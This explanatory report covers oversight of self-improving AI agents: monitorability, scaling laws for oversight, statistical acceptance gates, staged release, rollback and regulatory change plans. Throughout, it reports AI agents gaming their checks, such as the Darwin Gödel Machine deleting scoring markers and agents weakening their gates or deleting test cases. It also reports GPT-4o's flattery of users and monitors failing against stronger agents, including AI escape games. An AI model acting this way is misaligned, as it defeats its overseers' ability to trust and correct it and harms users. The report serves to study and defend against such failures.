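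The alert agent stores its lessons as text and does not retrain its model, so self-improvement mainly adds the problems in the last three rows. Switching off its learning would remove most of those problems, but it would not make the model's reasoning easier to read. If a company then replaced the model with a stronger one, the agent could still become harder to monitor.

Retraining may combine both kinds of difficulty. OpenAI found that a model can get better at controlling what its written reasoning contains through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text written by models. An agent that retrained itself would probably use one or both of these methods. OpenAI studied training by developers, so whether self-retraining has the same effect is still unknown.

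### What happens as the capability gap grows

A self-improving agent may also become more capable while its monitor stays the same. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much such a gap matters by having language models play four games. In each, an overseer tried to prevent or detect something that its opponent was trying to do. The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the opponent has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

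$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer and an opponent with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. If the opponent gains 100 points and the overseer stays the same, the overseer's chance of winning drops to 36%. With a gap of 400 points, it drops to 9%.

However, how much general ability helps each side varies from game to game. In one set of debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. When models hid flaws in computer code, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger attackers' code worked more often. Their working flaws were no better at escaping detection. A better monitor may therefore keep up with a better agent on some tasks and fall behind on others.

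Engels and colleagues also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They estimated how often this would work when the final model's general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
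| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Success fell further when the final models were stronger. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random in a single debate would be right half the time.

Adding intermediate steps makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose ability helps both sides equally, and the overseer has no advantage over an opponent of the same general ability. A single step across the 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point head start, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time. Breaking the gap into steps therefore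 helps only if the task already favours the overseer.

The exact percentages probably would not apply to a real company. In Wargames, the players described their plans to another model, which decided what happened, so nobody had to carry out an escape. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. The models are also old. The games are still useful evidence that the kind of task can matter as much as the size of the gap.

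*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. More computing time helped a weak monitor catch more from a strong agent, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also improved monitoring. A company can therefore close part of the gap between a weak monitor and a strong agent by spending more on the monitor, at least while the agent's reasoning remains readable.

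### Why changes written as text are easier to oversee

The best reply to these worries is that many self-improving agents write their changes as text. Unlike with retrained weights, an engineer can compare today's instructions with yesterday's to see what the agent added, and restore the old version. Even the final harness in Xu's experiment was only 430 lines, short enough to read in full. Taylor reports that text memory supports oversight, and that future agents could undermine that oversight by storing memories as lists of numbers or by continuing to update their weights during use.

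Reviewing the changes also takes little time. If the alert agent makes 4 updates a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the review takes one hour, compared with 42 hours for the false alarms in the earlier example. An engineer who rejects one bad rule can prevent every harmful action that would have followed from it. Restoring the old text keeps the rule out of later runs if the agent has not copied it elsewhere, but it does not undo actions the agent has already taken.

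Monitors also improve. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of December 2025* describes an AISI experiment in which one team tried to get harmful actions past a monitor while another team improved it. After three rounds, the monitor missed 6% of attacks, down from 67%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It ran on an older model than the agent it watched, so a weaker model can sometimes oversee a stronger one well. But a company would have to keep testing its monitor with new attacks and improving it as its agent changed. If the same false-alarm rate applied to each of 50,000 daily actions, reviewers would still have 500 false alarms to check each day.

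Even a readable change can have effects that a reader would not predict. An engineer who read SE-Agent's notes on fixing software would probably have approved them as ordinary coding advice. Only a test with harmful requests revealed that the notes made the agent much less likely to refuse to write malware.

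## Statistical tests for accepting a change the agent proposes

If reading a change does not reliably reveal its effects, an acceptance test has to establish them some other way. The strictest test is in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which requires the program to prove mathematically that a rewrite will bring more future reward than leaving the code alone. A program that leaves its code alone can keep searching for something better, so the proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting.

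The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program, the rewards and how the environment responds. The environment may be random, provided the axioms include what is known about the probabilities. For the alert agent, this would require a formal account of how faults arise in the web shop and how a language model reacts to every possible log. Nobody has such an account, and a better theorem prover would not supply one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also see the difficulty as obtaining the model and the proof rather than handling randomness. Even with good axioms, the machine must pass up any change that it cannot prove to be an improvement within its limits on time and memory.

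A team can instead run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their scores, but scores are noisy. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) reports two runs of effectively the same agent that solved 29 and 36 of 52 SWE-bench tasks. A rule that accepts any higher score would have counted this as a seven-task improvement.

### Why repeated tests need an error budget

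Suppose the alert agent adopts 20 updates a week, and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful despite passing its test. A year brings 1,040 updates. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful update is

$$1 - 0.999^{1040} \approx 0.65.$$

The usual 5% significance level is far too loose for accepting an agent's proposed changes. If the agent proposes 20 useless changes in a week, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

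To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, the team could divide it equally and allow each test an error chance of about 0.005%. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. But the team would have to know the number of tests in advance, and a deployed agent may keep proposing changes indefinitely. The team therefore needs a series of error chances that never adds up to more than 5%, however many tests it runs.

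### How the Statistical Gödel Machine spends the budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a statistical comparison on a chosen measure. The agent proposes a candidate and may run a quick screening test on it. The system then freezes both the candidate and the current version, reserves an error allowance, and compares them on fresh test cases. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that allowance. The test uses up its allowance whether or not the candidate passes.

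Let $\alpha_t$ be the greatest chance that test $t$ passes a candidate that is no better than the current version. If

$$\sum_t \alpha_t \le \alpha,$$

then the chance of ever adopting such a candidate is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that every adopted change is a real improvement on the chosen measure. This holds even if the agent uses all its earlier results to choose the next candidate.

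One suitable schedule is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

The series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, so these allowances add up to exactly $\alpha$. As they shrink, each test needs more evidence. For a simple test with a fixed number of trials, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_t)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the true gain and $\beta$ is the chance of missing it. The table uses $\mu = 5$ percentage points and $\beta = 10\%$. In each trial, both versions handle the same alert.

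| Test | Error allowance | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | about 9,200 |
| 10th | 0.0304% | about 15,200 |
| 100th | 0.000304% | about 20,700 |
| 1,040th | 0.0000028% | about 25,900 |

By the end of the year the allowance is about a million times smaller, yet the test needs less than three times as many trials. The size of the gain affects the number of trials much more. Confirming a 1-point gain takes 25 times as many, or about 229,000 for the first test. A more efficient test would need fewer, but few companies have thousands of alerts with known causes for testing each proposed note. The method therefore suits occasional large changes better than frequent small ones.

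The allowances can shrink more slowly. Sengupta makes the $t$-th allowance proportional to $1/(t \ln^2(t+1))$. With the same 5% budget, the first allowance is almost unchanged, but the 1,040th is about ten times as large. One obvious choice of scaling makes the allowances add up to 1.69 times the budget, so a team using it would think it had a 5% limit when the real limit was 8.5%.

### Tests that allow constant checking

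An ordinary test fixes the number of trials in advance. If the team checks the results after every alert and stops as soon as the update looks good, a useless update gets many chances to pass by luck.

An *e-value* avoids this by measuring evidence as money won in a betting game, an interpretation that *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on the new version in each trial. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the team can't expect to profit, whatever its strategy. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the new version is better.

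If the team bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its money, and $X$ is the new version's score minus the old version's, the trial multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda X$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a clear win multiplies it by 1.2, a clear loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

*Ville's inequality* limits the chance of a large gain by luck in a series of fair bets. The chance of ever doubling the money is at most one half, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. Because the limit covers the whole series, the team can check the results after every trial and stop whenever it likes. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

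Test $t$ passes when the money reaches $1/\alpha_t$. Under the schedule above, that threshold is about $33 for the first test, $3,290 for the tenth and $329,000 for the hundredth. With 20% bets, an unbroken run of wins would reach these amounts after 20, 45 and 70 trials. Once a test passes, the system can issue an *anytime-valid certificate*, which records the decision and how much of the error budget it used.

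This freedom makes the test somewhat less sensitive. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold is enough if the team commits to a maximum number of trials. Sensitivity also depends on the size of the bets. If every trial is a win or a loss and an improved version wins 55% of them, bets of 20% are slightly too large for such a small edge. The money typically stays flat, so a real improvement may never pass.

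### Updates that change the conditions of their own test

These tests assume that the trials resemble the agent's future work, but an update can change that work. If the alert agent starts restarting slow servers early, it will prevent some alerts and cause others, so last month's alerts become a poor guide to next month's.

Sengupta's gate subtracts a correction from a cautious estimate of the gain:

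$$\text{corrected gain} = \text{lower bound on the gain} - \varepsilon W_1$$

$W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two versions' scores. If both versions have the same number of scores, it is the average gap between them after sorting each list and pairing the scores in order. The factor $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) represents how strongly a change in the agent shifts its working conditions. Suppose the lower bound is 4 points and $W_1$ is 10 points. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a gain of 1 point remains and the update passes. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it becomes a loss of 1 point, and the update fails unless the team tolerates small losses.

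The correction also penalises real improvement, because $W_1$ is never smaller than the difference between the two average scores. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more and the team tolerates no loss, even an excellent update cannot pass. The team has to choose $\varepsilon$, since Sengupta has no reliable way to estimate it while the agent runs. There is also no proof that the whole gate remains safe when the agent generates its own proposals.

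In Sengupta's experiment, the gate accepted no edits. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the control system, so the main runs did not include it.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a program that estimates areas under curves, where they could calculate the true effect of every change. They did 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of proposals.

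| Acceptance rule | Runs with at least one false acceptance | Final success rate | Trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better score in 8 trials | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each proposal | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Proper confirmation prevented the errors, which all occurred in runs with harmful changes. The shared budget did no better than separate 5% tests and cost slightly more. When the program had to give more accurate answers, even the eight-trial rule made no errors, so the extra testing brought no benefit.

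In simulations with invented proposals, false acceptances occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the shared budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. Nearly all the false acceptances that the shared budget prevented were of changes with no effect, so it avoided little harm. It also blocked useful changes. In simulations where the largest possible gain was 10 points, the system adopted about 0.32 improvements per run with the shared budget and 1.30 with separate tests.

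A further calculation shows why. With at most 512 trials, the test had a 28.7% chance of confirming a true 10-point gain at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6% chance at that stricter level. A better betting strategy would help, but could not make up for so little data.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first proposal, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points in 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, and the system adopted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher during development but 0.02 points lower in the confirmation test, so the system rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but they are too few to estimate its long-term error rate. The researchers now treat their earlier learning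 experiments as exploratory, partly because the plotted evidence did not support some of the reported acceptances.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

A team may be willing to accept an occasional bad note if nearly all the others help. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, instead of the chance of accepting even one. Their system, TRUST, allows more error per test as the number of accepted updates grows. Up to a fixed maximum, the allowance is

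$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1} + 1),$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $\rho_t$ (rho) is the fraction to spend and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of updates accepted so far. Suppose 4% of the budget remains and the system spends a tenth of it. The allowance is 0.4% if it has accepted nothing and 2% if it has accepted four updates, so the winnings needed to pass fall from $250 to $50. Before each test, a language model reads the proposal and past results and can raise or lower $\rho_t$.

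When any update with a higher score was accepted, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates were inferior, across three benchmarks and two models. With TRUST, the average was 2.78%. TRUST also reached higher final scores than the earlier statistical gates it was compared with. A different statistical gate, the one in *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), lowered the rate of regressions in 19 of 20 settings, including from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4. These results are good evidence against accepting every update that scores higher.

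A limit on the share of bad updates is too weak for some jobs. At 2.78%, a thousand accepted updates would include about 28 inferior ones. That rate might be tolerable for notes on how to word a report, but not for rules on when to restart a server.

TRUST can also ignore losses below a chosen size, which can add up. With a tolerance of 1 point, ten updates that each lost 0.9 points would all count as acceptable, for a total loss of 9 points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software, in which statisticians call this kind of decline *bio-creep*.

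An improved average can also hide new failures on tasks that the agent used to handle. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates gains on tasks the agent fails from losses on tasks it already handles. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and an update adds 3 points to its overall score by fixing some of those failures. If scores on the other 80% change by no more than 2 points on average, the worst possible loss is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ points, which leaves a net gain of at least 1.4. As the agent improves, it has fewer failures left to fix, so eventually the possible gain no longer exceeds the worst possible loss and this rule cannot approve any more updates. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can keep approving updates beyond that point, but smaller gains may need more testing.

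### The shortage of fresh test cases

If the agent repeatedly learns which changes pass on the same 200 alerts, it will start to favour changes that happen to suit those alerts. Hiding the alerts from the agent does not solve this, because the results still influence its next proposal.

Wei and colleagues therefore require fresh cases in every round. If the agent offers up to $K$ candidates in each of $T$ rounds, and each round has $m$ new cases, a candidate must beat the current version by more than

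$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the total error budget. For five candidates a week over a year, 1,000 new alerts a week and a 5% budget, the required gain is about 13 points. The company would also need 52,000 new alerts during the year. HarnessBank and other systems reuse tasks when they screen candidates, so this guarantee does not apply to their screening.

Wu and colleagues draw a new random sample from a fixed pool of alerts for each test. This supports conclusions about the whole pool, but not about alerts outside it. TRUST raises the required score when a case may have appeared before. Its guarantee then holds only if reuse has inflated the scores by no more than the correction allows.

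### When learning guarantees survive self-modification

Another approach is to limit what the agent can become. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied a basic guarantee of learning theory that, with enough examples from any fixed source, a learner will probably perform almost as well on new cases as the best model available to it. They proved that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the set of all models the agent can reach has bounded *capacity*.

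The *VC dimension* measures the capacity of a set of models as the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. A single cut-off on a line can separate two points in every way, but it cannot give the middle of three points a different label from the outer two, whereas a polynomial with more terms can. If an agent keeps adding terms whenever they improve the fit, it can eventually match any set of labels, even random ones. A perfect score on past cases is then no evidence that the model will label the next case correctly.

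The limit on flexibility has to cover every version the agent could reach, not just each version separately. If each version of the alert agent is a fixed list of alerts and their causes, a single list has no flexibility. But an agent that can choose among all possible lists could choose one that matches last year's records perfectly and predicts nothing.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a test with two conditions. The *capacity cap* requires every new version to stay within a set of models the team fixed in advance. The *validation margin* requires the measured error to fall by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely measurement error for any model in that set and $\tau$ is the smallest real gain worth accepting.

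If $\varepsilon_V$ is 2 points and $\tau$ is 1 point, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. Up to 4 of those points could be measurement error, because the old version's error may look 2 points too high and the new version's 2 points too low. This means each accepted update lowers the true error by at least 1 point, so an agent that starts with 20% error and could at best reach 5% can make at most 15 updates.

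Because the margin covers every model under the cap at once, the team can reuse the same validation cases, provided it fixed the cap and the thresholds before seeing any results. The proof also assumes that all cases come independently from one unchanging source, which is no longer true when the web shop moves to a new payment provider. If the agent can change its memory, tools and workflow together, the cap must cover all combinations.

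Setting a finite cap for a real agent is easy, but setting a useful one is hard. Xu's final harness had 430 lines. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, there are $2^{137{,}600}$ possible texts of that length. A standard bound implies that measuring the error of all of them to within 2 points would take roughly 120 million test cases. A team could use far fewer test cases if it let the agent choose only among a few approved settings, but the agent would then have much less room to improve.

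The theorem concerns the worst case. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often work well on new data even though their capacity is too great for this kind of guarantee. An agent without a cap on its capacity may keep improving, but this theory cannot guarantee it.

### Harms the test does not measure

A test of one goal provides no evidence about harms that its score doesn't measure. More coding tests, for example, would not have revealed SE-Agent's drop in malware refusals. A team can test refusals separately and give that test part of the error budget, but it can test only for harms it has thought of.

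Even a large test can miss a rare but serious failure. Suppose an update improves most diagnoses but interrupts a database backup once in every 10,000 alerts. A test with 9,200 alerts has a 40% chance of missing the fault entirely. If the fault appears once, it will barely change the average score.

An agent may also exploit the test. The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee holds even if the agent makes many proposals, because each test uses part of the budget and draws fresh cases. The guarantee fails if the agent can see those cases before it settles on a proposal, or if it can alter the scoring, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did by deleting the markers. An agent that recognises the test may also pass without improving in real use.

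Wu and colleagues therefore keep the scorer, the test cases, the acceptance code and the record of the error budget out of the agent's reach. Wang, Dorchen and Jin add that an agent seeking higher scores may have an incentive to weaken the gate that limits it. If the agent is allowed to edit the gate, a second gate has to check those edits, and something has to protect the second gate too. They suggest making the gate unchangeable or enforcing it from outside the agent, but do not claim to have solved this problem.

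## Approval, staged release and rollback in practice

In production, ordinary access controls can protect the approval process from the agent. The agent may submit a change to itself, but the change is tested and installed by a separate system where the agent has no account.

Suppose the alert agent proposes a rule for web shop errors: check certificates first, and skip the database checks if one has expired.

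| Step | What happens to the rule | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The platform saves its exact text and the alerts that prompted it | No decision, since every proposal gets a record |
| Isolated test | A copy of the agent uses the rule on invented faults, cut off from live systems | Test software |
| Replay | The copy handles past alerts whose causes engineers have established | Test software, using limits the team set beforehand |
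| Approval | An engineer reads the rule and the results | The engineer, or software for minor kinds of change |
| Small release | The new version handles 5% of live alerts | Deployment software |
| Watch | A monitor compares the new version with the old one | The monitor flags problems and an engineer investigates |
| Keep or reverse | The rule reaches all alerts, or the old version returns | An engineer keeps it, but software can reverse it at a preset limit |

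This rule fails at the replay step, on an incident from last year in which a certificate expired while the database was also failing. The old version found both faults, but the new one stops after finding the expired certificate. The engineer cuts the second half of the rule. Because this changes the rule's text, the shorter version has to start again at the first step.

If the agent could edit the test, it could remove that night from the set of past alerts. If it could edit the record, it could change which alerts were listed as having prompted the rule. If it could edit the approval rule, it could class its own proposal as minor and bypass the engineer's approval. An agent might do such things without bad intentions. For example, while trying to get useful updates accepted, it might delete an awkward test case as out of date.

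### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this process. Its four stages are Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate.

In the Detect stage, a separate evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after every turn. It looks for a trend, because a low score halfway through a long task may only mean the task is unfinished. Ten scores in a row without a meaningful gain count as a stall if the best score so far is below 0.5. A fall of more than 0.15 from the best score counts as a regression. The evaluator then looks for a concrete error, such as a wrong tool call, and saves the session as a test case only if it finds one.

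The Notice stage writes the finding to a workspace outside the conversation. In the Heal stage, the agent reads the finding and writes a rule to prevent the failure.

Validate replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with some good scores worth preserving. The rule must improve the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one failure, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of accepted rules.

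The researchers compared agents with and without the harness on office apps, command-line work and customer service, using four models. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay decided 803 of the proposals:

| Result of the replay | Rules |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 420 |
| Rejected because the original failure did not improve | 172 |
| Rejected because the failure improved but something else got worse | 211 |

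A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted 631 of these rules, a third of them with a detected side effect.

Some of those side effects may be due to chance. The gate compares each replay with the score from the original session, and it picks failures that scored badly and protected cases that scored well. Scores this extreme tend to move back toward the average on a second attempt, even without a new rule. Replaying the same cases without the rule would show how much of the change was due to chance, but Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays agree. The gate also misses real side effects, because it replays at most two protected cases. The count of 211 could therefore be too high or too low, but it is still a good reason to test each rule on more than the failure that prompted it.

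The harness raised the average task score in all 16 comparisons, but usually only slightly. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the office-app benchmark AppWorld rose from 70.1% to 72.3%, one of only two statistically significant gains. Most of the runs with detailed records showed an advantage early on, before many rules had built up, so some of the gain may come from feedback during the task. The experiment did not include an agent that kept every rule immediately, so it does not show how much the gate itself contributed.

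The gate was much weaker on command-line tasks, where all 70 rules passed. A replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment, so the gate checked the next three sessions instead. When there was no earlier data, the default was that the failure had always occurred, so a rule passed unless the failure returned in all three sessions.

Rules that pass separately can also do harm together. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna's average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last, while its score went from 1.7 points above that of the agent without the harness to 1.6 points below. A second check, which replays the stored failures under the full set of rules, could not detect this decline because it consisted of small losses across many other tasks. A team could detect it by regularly comparing the agent with a copy that has no learned rules.

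The extra oversight raised total spending from $177 to $304. It also slowed the agents down, mainly because they waited for the evaluator after each turn. With Terra, an AppWorld attempt took 109 seconds instead of 17. That delay would probably be acceptable for an alert agent, but a customer in a live chat might not wait.

### Tests written before the change

The Self-Healing Harness builds its tests from failures as they happen. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) instead has the team write the tests for a new capability before anyone builds it. Every later version must pass all the earlier tests. The full set grew from 122 to 563 tests over six further releases of Soni's own agent software.

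Soni also tests the safety checks by giving each one a deliberately broken system that it must reject. A team could test the alert agent's gate the same way by occasionally submitting the flawed certificate rule.

In Soni's first form of self-improvement, the agent can propose only changes to its safety policy, such as a new threshold or a blocked type of action. Separate software checks whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser. A stricter policy can take effect automatically after passing its tests, but a looser one always needs a person's approval. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect on past cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In a demonstration, the agent had been notifying someone at a risk score of 0.80 and lowered that threshold to 0.59.

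Stricter rules are not always safer in operations work. If the alert agent keeps lowering its threshold, engineers will start ignoring its notices, and a ban on restarts could prolong an outage. Many useful changes, such as the rule to check certificates first, are neither stricter nor looser.

A later version can also change how the agent does its tasks. In one run, it raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that lowered accuracy. The result is encouraging, but Soni wrote both the system and its tests. The exhaustive checks cover simplified models with at most 291 states and leave out the language model's behaviour.

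AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* is stricter about timing and warns Amazon's cloud customers against letting agents modify themselves while they run. It recommends testing every change offline and releasing it gradually. Noisy feedback can make an agent worse, and a bad automatic update can reach every copy in use. The guidance also recommends an alarm for when feedback stops arriving, because a broken feedback system can otherwise go unnoticed.

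Amazon's own DevOps Agent is less strict than the company's written advice, since each new file of best practices takes effect by default. The Self-Healing Harness also lets a new rule influence live work while the gate is still testing it. A bad rule mostly wastes an engineer's time if the agent only writes reports, but Amazon's written advice is the better policy for an agent that restarts servers.

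### Release to a small share of traffic

A small release limits the damage from a bad update, but rare faults take longer to find. Suppose the company receives 1,000 alerts a week and the new version mishandles 1 in 100. A full release would cause about ten mistakes in the first week. A 5% release would handle 50 alerts a week and cause one mistake every two weeks on average.

However, the chance of seeing the fault at all in the first week is only

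$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

The team would need 299 alerts, or about six weeks, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. It could shorten the wait by moving to 25% of alerts after a quiet first week, which would give it a 92% chance of seeing the fault in the second week.

The two versions also need separate memories. If they share one, the old version also uses what the new one has learned, so the team can no longer compare the two fairly or roll back to a clean copy.

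### An update that passed its checks

A small release helps only if someone measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

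The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

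The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because such trials also count thumbs-up ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings teaches the model to flatter, and the flattery then counts as a success in the trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good.

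OpenAI's staff ran this loop throughout. They chose the rewards, read the results and approved the release, and the model proposed none of the changes. An agent that saves its own lessons from ratings, like the simulated one that learned to give unreasonable refunds, might have no expert tester to notice that something feels off.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback changes which version acts next, but it does not undo the effects of past actions. For example, restoring the old GPT-4o did not take back any advice the new one had given.

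| Effect of a bad update | What remains after rollback | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends customers a false outage notice | The message in their inboxes | Send a correction |
| The agent pays a refund that nobody was owed | The money in the customer's account | Ask for it back or accept the loss |
| The agent posts a password in public | Any copies that people made | Change the password |
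| The agent leaks customers' home addresses | Any copies that people made | Warn the customers |
| The agent copies a bad lesson into another skill | The copy | Find it and delete it |

The case in the last row is the hardest to handle. Suppose the team discovers a bad lesson 30 days after the agent learned it, by which time the agent has made 120 more updates. Restoring the version from before the lesson also discards the good updates made since. Deleting only the lesson may leave later rules that the agent derived from it.

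A better approach is to record which earlier lessons each new one came from, so that software can delete a bad lesson and everything derived from it. Soni checked this deletion method in a simplified memory with 273 possible states. In a real agent, the record may have gaps. For example, the agent might follow a bad lesson during an alert and then save a conclusion without naming the lesson as its source. The platform could log every lesson the agent read before saving a note, but deleting notes based on that log would also remove many harmless ones.

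Chen and colleagues recommend testing, after a repair, whether the bad influence returns once the agent resumes learning. The team can run this test on a copy of the agent.

Preventing irreversible actions is easier than repairing their effects. During a small release, the new version can draft customer notices for an engineer to send, and the payment system can be set to block refunds from the new version. The team can also run the new version on live alerts without executing its actions, and compare its decisions with the old version's.

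### Approving a range of changes in advance

Approving every update separately is slow, and in medicine it can require a new application to a regulator. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*. Manufacturers generally lock these devices after authorisation, so their models do not keep learning.

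A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer apply for advance approval of some changes. The application includes a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes each planned change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. These plans are optional, and FDA's current guidance on them, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding.

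In a webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the system faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate would not need a new application. A version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug would need one, because the plan does not mention that change.

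Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original when tested on patients who were not in the training data. It also had to perform no worse than the old version on subgroups of patients.

A plan can also cover changes that software installs automatically. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA suggested that manufacturers set clear boundaries for these changes, and it recommended that all plans contain a limited number of specific changes that manufacturers can test. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the changes may apply to every device or only to those at one hospital, but the device must keep its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires new FDA approval, much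 as the alert agent must not edit its own approval rule.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider defined it during the first one and included it in the technical documentation. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

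An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A separate proposal would add change plans to the EU's medical device law. To avoid the cost of a new assessment, manufacturers now often sell models that never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

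### Whether an open-ended agent fits such a plan

Neither set of rules is likely to cover an agent that monitors a web shop, but its owner could still write such a plan. Some changes would fit easily. For example, if the agent has six diagnostic checks, the plan could let it run them in any order, as long as it runs all six and still correctly diagnoses at least 90% of a set of past faults. The same test works for all 720 possible orders.

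Free-text lessons are a poor fit for plans that set tests in advance. A plan that lets the agent "save lessons that improve diagnosis" gives the purpose of the change but not its content, so nobody can tell which tests would suit it. A plan for coding lessons, for example, would probably not have included the malware test that exposed the problem with SE-Agent's notes.

The number of combinations of changes is another obstacle. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess planned changes both separately and together. A team could test all 32 combinations of five optional changes, but the 70 rules that Luna had accumulated have more than a billion trillion combinations.

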